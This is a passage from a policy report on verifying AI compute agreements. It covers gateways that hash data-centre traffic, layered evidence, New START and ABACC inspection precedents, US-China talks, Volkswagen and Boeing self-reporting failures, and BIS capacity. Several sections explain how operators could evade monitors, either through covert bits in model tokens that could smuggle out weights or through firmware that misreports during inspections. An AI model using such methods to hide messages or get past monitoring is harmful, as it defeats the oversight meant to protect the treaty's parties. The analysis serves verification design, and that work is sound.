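Both designs need new hardware in or around every chip. Recording the data that enter and leave an existing data centre may be quicker. In Simmons's problem, both sides could safely read the seismic measurements, but a data centre's traffic includes customers' messages and possibly the AI model itself. The operator therefore has to keep the data and give the verifier only their hashes.

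*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes duplicate recorders from separate supply chains. The two sides would compare the recorders' hashes. The verifier could later choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator would then have to supply the original data to a small sealed cluster inside its own data centre. The cluster would contain at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set would rerun the work, and the cluster would release a verdict only if they all agreed.

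Cankaya avoids processors that both sides would have to trust because researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics for nuclear treaties and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The shared parts of Cankaya's system are mostly made of glass. An optical splitter, for example, can be two fused strands of fibre that send the same light in two directions. It contains no logic, and inspectors can take one to a laboratory at a moment's notice. Both sides must also trust the one-way links and the guards who stop anyone from bypassing the recorders. The design still relies partly on outsiders because it uses a third party's computers.

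A June 2026 proposal by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, sets out the recorder in more detail. All traffic between the cluster and the outside world would pass through a gateway, which would treat outgoing data roughly as follows:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a secret message. The new values combine a random number from each side, and each side has to commit to its number before it sees the other's.
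2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a signal.
3. A processor that the verifier relies on hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything on that line. The operator recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else has left.

The first step also deals with Simmons's worry about random numbers, at least for packet headers, because neither side can choose the values alone.

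Random checks limit how much work has to be rerun. If an operator had misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was. The two sides would still have to trust the splitters, the guarded site and the separate facility that reruns the work.

The largest remaining leak is in the AI's own answers. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choose among likely tokens partly at random. Small differences in arithmetic also make it hard to reproduce an answer exactly. A cheating operator could use this freedom to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, even if the verifier reran the model. In a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to:

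200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, someone could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues call this a worst case, and the leak could be much smaller if operators recorded enough detail for others to reproduce each answer exactly. Someone could also send a message by faking hardware failures, but only at about 1,000 bits a day.

The gateway makes it hard to export the results of secret work but doesn't stop the work itself. A state that wanted only a yes-or-no answer from a secret computation would need to smuggle out just one bit. The design also doesn't limit hidden messages going in, and it hasn't yet been tested on real hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers, however, have built switches that clean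 headers at that higher speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team.

### Six layers of evidence

If every technical design has gaps, a treaty shouldn't depend on a single design. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* after a literature review and 18 expert interviews. They propose six largely independent layers, any of which could in principle verify compliance if states implemented it fully.

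| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of a chip's activity | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network recorders | Data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals, compared with declared work | Methods are unfinished and need separate trusted computers |
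| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from staff | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

If three layers each missed a violation half the time and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only one time in eight. In practice they may fail together. For example, a corrupt guard could let someone bypass the network recorder and also interfere with the power meter. The three layers that depend on people are valuable partly because they don't share these weaknesses. States could also use them now, whereas Baker and colleagues think a cheat could probably evade the other three until research has advanced considerably.

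Whistleblowers and spies can also reveal undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten write in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require less computation. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which located the buildings housing only about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency should do better.

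But states will disagree about which kinds of spying a treaty permits. Cold War arms treaties protected "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) pointed out in 1985 that the term was vague, and that a method lost this protection if one party didn't accept it as legitimate. States would find it much harder to accept hacking into a data centre than photographing a missile silo from space.

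### How New START's inspections ended

The United States and Russia have inspected each other more than any other rivals have. Their New START treaty, in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. No international agency took part. The two sides exchanged data twice a year and gave every missile a unique identifier, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. Inspectors could choose a missile, have the host country open its nose, and count the warheads inside, which were covered to hide their design.

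The procedure shows that rivals can confirm a fact without revealing related secrets. Sending hashes from a data centre has the same purpose. By early 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

Both sides paused inspections under the treaty in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. Russia also postponed the next meeting of the joint commission set up to settle such disputes. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but said Russia would keep to its limits. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, its limits had applied without inspections for almost six years.

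A neutral agency might not have kept New START inspectors in Russia either, since Iran has shut the IAEA out of its bombed nuclear sites. But an agency would have had its own staff, archive and access to the Security Council, whereas New START's commission could not meet without Russia.

Losing inspections would do more harm to an AI treaty than to a missile treaty. The United States can still watch Russian missile bases from space, and a missile takes years to develop and deploy. Satellites can't show what a data centre is computing, and a state could begin a forbidden training run as soon as the inspectors left. A treaty could require recorders to keep running during a political dispute and make switching them off a separate violation, but it couldn't force the host state to keep the power on.

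### The Brazilian-Argentine agency

Brazil and Argentina combined mutual inspection with an international check. Both had developed uranium enrichment, partly in secret, and each suspected the other of wanting a nuclear weapon. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, to account for all their nuclear material. Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine sites, and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones. The IAEA also inspects the sites under an agreement with both countries and ABACC, and must reach its own conclusions.

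This arrangement makes up for a weakness of purely mutual inspection, which is that outsiders may suspect two neighbours of ignoring each other's violations, particularly if both want to keep some activity secret. The neighbours have the expertise and motive to look closely, while the IAEA gives other governments a reason to believe the result. Under a similar arrangement for chips, American and Chinese inspectors might do most of the checking while an international body verifies the same signatures and seals.

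International inspectors may still want more access than the host will give. In 2004 Brazil screened off the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from the IAEA, saying it was protecting its technology. Under a compromise, inspectors could see the pipes and connections but not the centrifuges. An AI company would probably demand the same protection for its servers.

ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency shared by Argentina and Brazil, is a weaker precedent for enemies because the two countries built much of their trust before creating it. Both had returned to civilian rule by 1985, and their presidents had already visited each other's nuclear sites. Neither had a nuclear arsenal to protect. The United States and China would start with much less trust and, in AI, with more to lose.

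### More than two sides, or unequal ones

Mutual inspection gets complicated quickly as states join. Ten states form 45 pairs, and each pair needs agreed procedures and two sets of inspectors. Adding states also complicates checks built into hardware. If ten countries each put a processor in a chip and all the outputs had to match, any one country could stop the chip from working. Aarne and Petrie therefore think their two-processor design would work best with only two blocs, each made up of states that trust one another. *Authentication of Data for Monitoring a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, from Sandia, recommends public-key methods for treaties with many members, because they let every member check the same signature without adding its own device.

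Countries outside the two blocs would have to rely on one of them. An Indian government that trusted neither Washington nor Beijing might believe a verdict both agreed on, because the two have opposing interests. But they might also agree to overlook each other's violations while enforcing the rules on everyone else.

The two sides also need roughly equal abilities. Each must be able to design a security processor, examine the other's, and send inspectors who understand what they see. China and the United States can both do this, and a simple security processor can be made without the most advanced factories. A small state with the legal right to inspect a large one might not know where to look.

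Equal inspection quotas would also be unfair to the country with fewer data centres. If each side could make 18 inspections a year, a country with 20 large data centres would have almost all of them inspected, while one with 200 would have fewer than a tenth. Quotas based on the number of chips would be fairer, but the country with more chips, probably the United States, would have to admit more inspectors than it could send. American negotiators might find that hard to defend in Congress, even though each chip would face the same scrutiny.

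Two rival states also have no third party to settle disputes. If the hashes don't match, the cause may be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheater can plausibly blame a malfunction, and that an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. The rivals would need to agree in advance how much more the operator must reveal after each unexplained fault, and perhaps name an outside laboratory to examine disputed equipment.

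### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They held the first dialogue in September as part of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). During President Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, they agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold another round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

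The September announcements do not mention verification. The incident channel could still help with it later, because the two governments would need a way to ask about an unexplained reading before either accused the other.

Chow reports that former American officials support the talks partly for the insight they offer into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing could reasonably worry that inspections would serve the same purpose. Moscow similarly regarded checks without disarmament as close to espionage during the Cold War, while Washington considered promises to disarm empty without adequate checks, a disagreement SIPRI described as basic. China might likewise refuse to admit inspectors until the United States had agreed to limits on both countries.

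Rival states could test verification equipment before they agree on any limits. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada, to compare methods for verifying the 150-kiloton limit in a treaty signed in 1974. The treaty came into force in 1990. An equivalent test for AI would be much easier to arrange. Cankaya and colleagues think a single AI server, a gateway and a verification server would be enough for a first demonstration. Engineers from both countries could try to smuggle data past the gateway, using a public model that neither side needs to protect.

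## Do companies report honestly on themselves? Volkswagen and Boeing

Whoever verifies evidence from AI chips will depend partly on what companies report about themselves. Carmakers and aircraft makers have given regulators such reports for decades. In two well-documented cases, Volkswagen's diesel cars and Boeing's 737 MAX, the companies' reports misled regulators.

The Volkswagen and Boeing scandals show how false or incomplete evidence got past experienced regulators, and what eventually exposed it. People study these cases because they went wrong, so they are not evidence of how often companies cheat.

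### How Volkswagen's cars passed the test

Before selling a new model in the United States, a carmaker must show that the model's exhaust stays within legal limits. The carmaker runs most of the tests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of them. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn without moving the car. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The main American schedule lasts 31 minutes and covers about 18 km.

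Emissions tests follow a fixed schedule so that regulators can compare cars, but this also makes the tests easy to recognise. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only then. The software used signs such as the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, since a car whose wheels turn for half an hour without any steering is almost certainly on rollers.

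The software weakened the emissions controls during normal driving, which reduced wear on the equipment. The cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

The laboratory's readings were accurate. The cars ran clean on the test rollers, so better laboratory instruments would not have caught the fraud.

### The road tests

The discovery began after researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that diesel cars on European roads emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, then hired West Virginia University to test cars built for the stricter American limits. The ICCT expected these cars to be cleaner.

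For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) borrowed one car from a private owner and rented two others. They fitted each with a portable system that measured its exhaust as it drove. Five routes in California covered motorway, city and mountain driving. The California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The study did not name the models, but one of the researchers later did (Thiruvengadam, 2019).

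| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Less than half the limit |
| BMW X5 | Within the limit, except on the mountain route (about 10 times) | Not tested |

Unusual driving could not explain the gap. One route followed nearly the same Los Angeles streets that engineers had used to develop the original American test, and the Jetta still emitted at least 15 times the limit. The engines were also warm from the start, which normally reduces emissions. On a drive of nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, the Passat averaged six times the limit but met it on flat stretches at a steady speed.

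Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of fraud and warned against generalising from three cars. But their results gave regulators a discrepancy that Volkswagen had to explain. The university received about $69,000 for the work, according to Thiruvengadam. At the time, American rules required road tests for heavy vehicles but not for cars.

### Sixteen months of explanations

The study appeared in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. The EPA and California then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the high emissions.

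In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee defied his supervisors and told Californian officials that the cars behaved differently on test rollers than on the road. The company formally admitted the deception in early September. On 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars, as Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) reports. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

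Volkswagen pleaded guilty in an American court in 2017. According to the statement of facts it accepted, engineers objected to the software in 2006, and a supervisor told them to continue and not get caught. The company also used a later update to make the software better at recognising tests, while telling regulators that the update would improve the cars. A chipmaker could hide a similar change in a firmware update.

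Volkswagen gave up its explanations and confessed only after regulators had repeated the measurements and blocked its new models, so the road tests alone would not have been enough. The EPA also told all carmakers that it would add tests to find such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

### Why European approval missed the fraud

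A carmaker needs approval from only one EU country to sell a model in all of them. Before the scandal, it could choose which national authority approved the model and pay the laboratory that ran or witnessed the tests. A strict authority risked losing business to a lenient one, much as honest auditors lost work in Gujarat. The European test was shorter and gentler than the American one, and few authorities checked cars again once they were on sale.

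European officials knew that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in laboratory tests. The ICCT (2014) compiled measurements from 15 cars over 97 trips, and nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a group already helping the Commission to design road tests. But officials mostly treated the gap as a weakness in the laboratory test. In 2007 the EU had banned such software, which the law calls "defeat devices", but a European Parliament inquiry later found that no national authority had looked for it before the American case.

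The EU then changed the test and the system of checks. Road tests became part of the approval of new models in September 2017. A regulation passed in 2018, which took effect in September 2020, gave more organisations the power to recheck cars:

- Each country must test vehicles already on the market, at a rate of at least one for every 40,000 newly registered the year before.
- The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.
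- Independent laboratories can obtain the technical data they need to repeat emissions tests.
- The Commission reviews the national authorities' work.

Carmakers still pay for the original approval tests, so the reform relies on the risk that somebody else will check the results. At one test per 40,000 vehicles, a country that registers 2.8 million cars a year carries out only 70 tests. But cars of the same model share software, so one suspicious car can expose all of them. The same is true of AI chips running the same firmware, if the firmware treats every chip alike.

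### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Volkswagen deceived its regulators from outside, but at Boeing some employees worked on the regulator's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new airliner design, and since 1958 the law has let it delegate some of that work to qualified people in industry. According to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), about 7,500 private individuals and organisations have this authority, while the FAA's own certification service has about 1,340 staff. The Transportation Secretary appointed the committee, a panel of aviation experts, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

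Boeing had 1,399 of these delegated employees in early 2020. They checked designs and test results against FAA rules, and Boeing paid their salaries. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company also selected them, and they reported to its managers. An FAA office supervised the unit and audited its work.

The FAA decides which parts of a project it will approve itself and which it will delegate to the manufacturer. It divided the 737 MAX into 93 certification plans, initially kept 58 of them, and delegated more as the project went on. It reviewed the flight controls for several years before delegating their final approval to Boeing. Because the FAA reviewed the design, but with an incomplete understanding of it, Boeing's approval of its own aeroplane doesn't fully explain the failure.

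### What the FAA was not told about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to push the nose down in those conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False sensor readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

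The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces what Boeing's employees knew:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four delegated employees knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
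- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. A delegated employee agreed to the plan.
- In 2015 a delegated employee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty readings, but did not tell the FAA.
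- In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with its request about the manual. It also accepted that the delegated employees' silence did not always break FAA rules. For example, Boeing had no duty to share the 2012 simulator result.

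The FAA also failed to pass information between its own offices. Its flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers said they did not, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). Boeing could have informed the engineers by sending them updated certification documents, but AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that it did not.

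The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021). The FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that Boeing's system did not give its delegated staff enough independence.

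### Pressure on the people doing the checking

Boeing had evidence of this problem before the aircraft entered service. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the delegated employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee got the survey from a whistleblower, not from Boeing. The results do not show that pressure caused any particular MCAS decision.

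Pressure also reached the regulator. The committee describes FAA managers overruling their own experts in Boeing's favour on a rudder cable in the 737 MAX and on lightning protection in the 787. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 34 per cent of respondents gave fear of retribution as one reason employees do not report safety problems. Moving all of Boeing's delegated work to the FAA would therefore not have guaranteed independent decisions.

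Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that, even after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again.

### The case for delegation

The Special Committee still recommended keeping delegation. FAA engineers can lose touch with new technology after they leave industry, while a manufacturer's engineers work with it every day. The committee also expected that if the FAA checked everything itself, a backlog would delay new designs, including safer ones. European and Canadian regulators delegate work too.

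Its other argument is that deaths on American airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, while delegation was expanding. This is good evidence that delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but weaker evidence that delegation made flying safe, because training, technology and accident data also improved. The comparison also starts in a year with two major American crashes, and it leaves out the deaths in the two 737 MAX crashes because both airlines were foreign.

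The experts the Special Committee interviewed said that treating the 737 MAX as an entirely new design would not have made it safer. But the committee's job was to improve the process, and it did not investigate the crashes or try to assign blame. Senior Republicans on the House committee also stressed that the FAA had followed its process (Air Freight News, *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement*, 2020).

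The Democratic staff drew the opposite lesson from the same fact, arguing that if an aircraft could meet the rules and then crash twice in five months, the rules needed fixing. On this point they have the better argument, because the process did not require Boeing to reveal some of the most important evidence. That is a reason to require disclosure and protect delegated staff, but it doesn't show that the FAA could do without those staff.

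### Authority withdrawn and returned

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees but made it approve each of them individually. The law required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and the FAA to review assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating approval of a critical feature. It also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and allowed larger fines for putting undue pressure on delegated staff. Just after the law passed, Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that involved such pressure, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

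The FAA had already taken back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each new aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. It did this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. The FAA then limited Boeing's production.

A month later, an expert panel created by the 2020 law reported that Boeing's reforms had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with delegated staff, but that managers could still retaliate against those staff through pay and layoff decisions.

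The FAA has returned authority to Boeing gradually. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA issue them in alternating weeks, so the FAA can compare Boeing's decisions with its own. A chip regulator could use the same method to test a company before trusting it with more of the work.

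### What carries over to chips

Checking computation is very different from checking car exhaust or flight controls. The Volkswagen and Boeing cases are most similar to a chipmaker vouching for its own hardware or an AI developer reporting its own training runs.

| | Volkswagen | Boeing | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the maker | Accurate test results from cars that behaved differently on the road | Incomplete accounts of MCAS | Signed reports from hardware and firmware that the maker designed |
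| Independent measurement | Road tests exposed the excess | FAA flight tests included MCAS, but not the combinations of mechanical and human failure behind the crashes | Outsiders can measure power use, network traffic and signal delays |
| Access to design data | Regulators did not find the hidden software function | Key FAA engineers did not know about the redesign | Much of the firmware is secret |
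| Staff who object | A supervisor overruled engineers | Delegated employees raised concerns inside Boeing | Engineers may know of flaws that no attestation reveals |

Signed records are harder to alter afterwards than a company's written reports. Signatures would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, though, because its cars lowered their emissions during laboratory tests and the company had no need to alter the results. Chip firmware could cheat in the same way, by counting operations correctly during an inspection and leaving some out at other times. The chipmaker would also have built the counter, whereas Volkswagen did not supply the instruments that measured its exhaust.

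The risk that a chipmaker will report dishonestly depends on what it gains by doing so. Nvidia earns money from the customers it would check, but has no obvious reason to hide a particular customer's training run. A company that trains models on chips it designed has a more direct motive to hide its own runs.

Inspectors could run an equivalent of the road test by measuring chips without revealing the test. An inspector could rent eight chips under an ordinary customer's name and run a job of known size, say 10^20 operations. If each chip performed 5 × 10^14 operations a second, the job would take about seven hours, and the inspector could compare the signed total with the true one. Doing this at many data centres would make it hard to use firmware to falsify the totals everywhere.

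The method would miss firmware that misreported only for chosen customers, or only after a secret command. Volkswagen's software had to work in millions of ordinary cars, but a chipmaker could sign special firmware for a single data centre. Inspectors would therefore also need to match each chip's firmware to source code they had read, as Britain tried to do with Huawei's equipment. Some facts can't be measured from outside the chip at all, such as whether a manufacturer has kept a copy of the chip's secret key.

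The people who build the chips may be the best source for those facts. The delegated employees at Boeing shared their doubts with colleagues who had a schedule to keep. A chip engineer who learns that a counter misses operations, or that somebody has copied a key, should have a legal duty to tell the verifier directly, and the company should then have no say over that engineer's pay or job.

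## Can governments run the checking systems?

A government that doubts what companies report about their chips could check the evidence itself. One ordinary server could handle weekly checks of a million chips, since it would receive fewer than two attestations a second. Tech Policy Press considers government checks of chip locations unrealistic because they would take "vast infrastructure" and reliable international cooperation, but this is too pessimistic about the infrastructure. It is harder to find people who can secure the system and follow up its alerts, and to get chipmakers to cooperate.

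| Task | What it needs | What is hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | A database of each chip's serial number, public key, owner and location | Reports of resales abroad |
| Landmark servers | 100 to 500 computers at known places | Very little |
| Key storage | Tamper-resistant devices that sign without releasing the key | Trustworthy staff, at least two for each use |
| Approved values | A new signed list for every firmware release | The chipmaker's cooperation, and engineers who can review the code |
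| Revocation | A way to reject stolen keys within hours | Early warning from the chipmaker |
| Round-the-clock operation | About five people for each post | Steady funding |
| Investigation of alerts | Analysts, agents and inspectors abroad | All three |
| Defence against state attackers | Constant monitoring and regular test attacks | Security specialists |

The servers are cheap. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of IAPS assumed 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, on top of less than $1 million for firmware. The IAPS report's summary gives a lower estimate of under $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects location checks to scale better than inspections as the number of chips grows.

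AI Frontiers suggests renting the servers from cloud providers. That would save time, but some of those providers may own the chips under inspection. A verifier should avoid relying on a server in the inspected party's building.

A registry is also technically simple. IAPS cites the precedent of mobile networks, which already check phones against central registers and block those reported stolen. But a chip registry has to cover every chip, while the phone registers only need to list stolen phones, and it will be out of date wherever resellers fail to report their sales.

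### BIS's money and staff

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The administration had requested $303 million, according to the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). Congress granted $44 million of the $112 million increase requested.

The administration requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. The House bill would provide the full amount (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*), and the Senate version would provide $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). But the fiscal year began in October under a stopgap bill that runs only to 11 December (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Such bills usually keep agencies' funding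 near the previous year's level.

Even the most expensive landmark network would cost less than 3 per cent of $450 million. Most of the new money would pay for people. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. According to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the request would raise the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, and its officials abroad from 25 to 65. A year earlier, BIS had said that the average agent was handling 26 cases and 19 leads.

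The request also includes $11.7 million for 38 engineers and other technical experts, or about $308,000 each. They would decide licence questions and testify in criminal cases, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A verification service would need more such people. At the same rate, 40 specialists would cost about $12 million a year, which BIS could afford if Congress approved anything close to the request. Hiring them would be harder, because chipmakers and AI companies want the same engineers.

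Annual budgets are also a problem for a service that can't stop. A 43-day US government shutdown in late 2025 slowed licence reviews, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. During the shutdown of 2018–19, more than 80 security certificates on government websites expired. A chip verifier would need funding that lasts several years, or contractors paid in advance.

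### A thousand false alarms a week

If a verifier checked one million chips every week and 0.1 per cent of the checks failed by mistake, it would get 1,000 false alerts a week, or 52,000 a year. In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, covering all kinds of controlled goods. Visiting a site for every false alert would take 28 times as many visits as that. Even an hour of desk work on each alert would occupy about 29 people full time, a tenth of the present enforcement unit.

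A well-designed system would first repeat the check, which a chip that had moved to China would keep failing. If the errors were independent, a second attempt would reduce false alerts to about one a week, and a third to about one every 19 years.

Many errors are not independent. If a cable breaks or a network company reroutes its traffic, every chip in a building may repeatedly fail its checks. These alerts arrive together, so one phone call might explain hundreds of them. Dead chips are harder to handle, because retesting doesn't help and a smuggler could report a stolen chip as broken. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year that one study of Nvidia chips found, a million chips would produce about 87 permanent failures a week. BIS could require owners to keep failed chips and send in a random sample.

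The 0.1 per cent rate is an assumption, and the true rate could be far higher. If landmark servers were too distant, the strictest version of the timing test might fail more than half of honest chips. The operator should measure the rate on known chips before anyone relies on the alerts.

Region locking would spare the investigators some work, but at the same error rate it would wrongly shut down 1,000 chips a week unless the system retested them first. Without retesting, the agency would need staff to restore service as well as staff to find smugglers.

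Better alerts would still help BIS choose where to look. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined checks for goods diverted to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand and tracked suspicious ones in spreadsheets. One searched for transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. None prepared a risk assessment. A list of chips that had failed three location checks would be a better starting point.

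The audit also found problems with the follow-up to alerts. Of 676 checks, 94 ended without a clear answer, for example because inspectors couldn't find the business or get into the building. Staff did not always open an investigative lead when a check went badly. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus in that period and had closed only seven, though cases usually take four or five years.

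The audit is about old procedures and a small staff, and BIS agreed with four of its six recommendations. Some of the work could also be automated. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where companies would upload their export documents and language models would compare them. Analysts would then have more time for alerts that need a person to call a data centre or question a reseller.

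### Passports and federal identity cards

Governments already run large systems of keys and certificates. More than 140 countries issue electronic passports, which contain a chip with signed data about the holder. Each country has its own signing authority, which uses a root key to certify the keys that sign passports. Since 2007, a directory run by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has helped border authorities obtain each other's certificates. Many of these countries are small or poor, so an ordinary government can evidently guard a root key, although private companies often supply the equipment.

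In February 2018 two senators revealed that US border officers still lacked the software to verify the signatures on electronic passports, although they had been using machines that could read the chips since 2007. The certificates were available, but nobody had finished the system for checking them. A chip regulator might likewise collect attestations for years without verifying them properly.

The US federal public-key infrastructure is closer to a working verifier. It issues and checks the certificates on the identity cards of millions of government employees and contractors. The General Services Administration operates its root authority, and several large departments run authorities beneath it. Smaller agencies can buy certificates from approved companies, which must undergo regular outside audits. When cardholders leave their jobs, the issuer ends their access by revoking their certificates.

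These systems weaken the claim that governments can't manage certificates, but they are easier to run than chip verification. A passport's data stay the same for years, while a chip's approved values change with every firmware release. The government also knows which passports and cards are genuine because it issues them, whereas it would have to rely on Nvidia to identify genuine AI chips. BIS has some leverage because it could make export licences conditional on Nvidia providing up-to-date values and promptly reporting stolen keys.

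### Stolen records and keys

State hackers have repeatedly broken into American government systems. In 2006 attackers working through Chinese servers forced BIS itself to replace hundreds of computers and cut off its staff's normal internet access for more than a month. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check data on 21.5 million people. American officials attributed that theft to China.

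A chip registry would be a similarly attractive target for thieves, but it would contain only public keys, which can't be used to forge attestations. The verifier's own signing key would be more useful to them because they could use it to issue false passes. The registry and the signing key should therefore be on separate systems with different staff, and verdicts should require a threshold signature.

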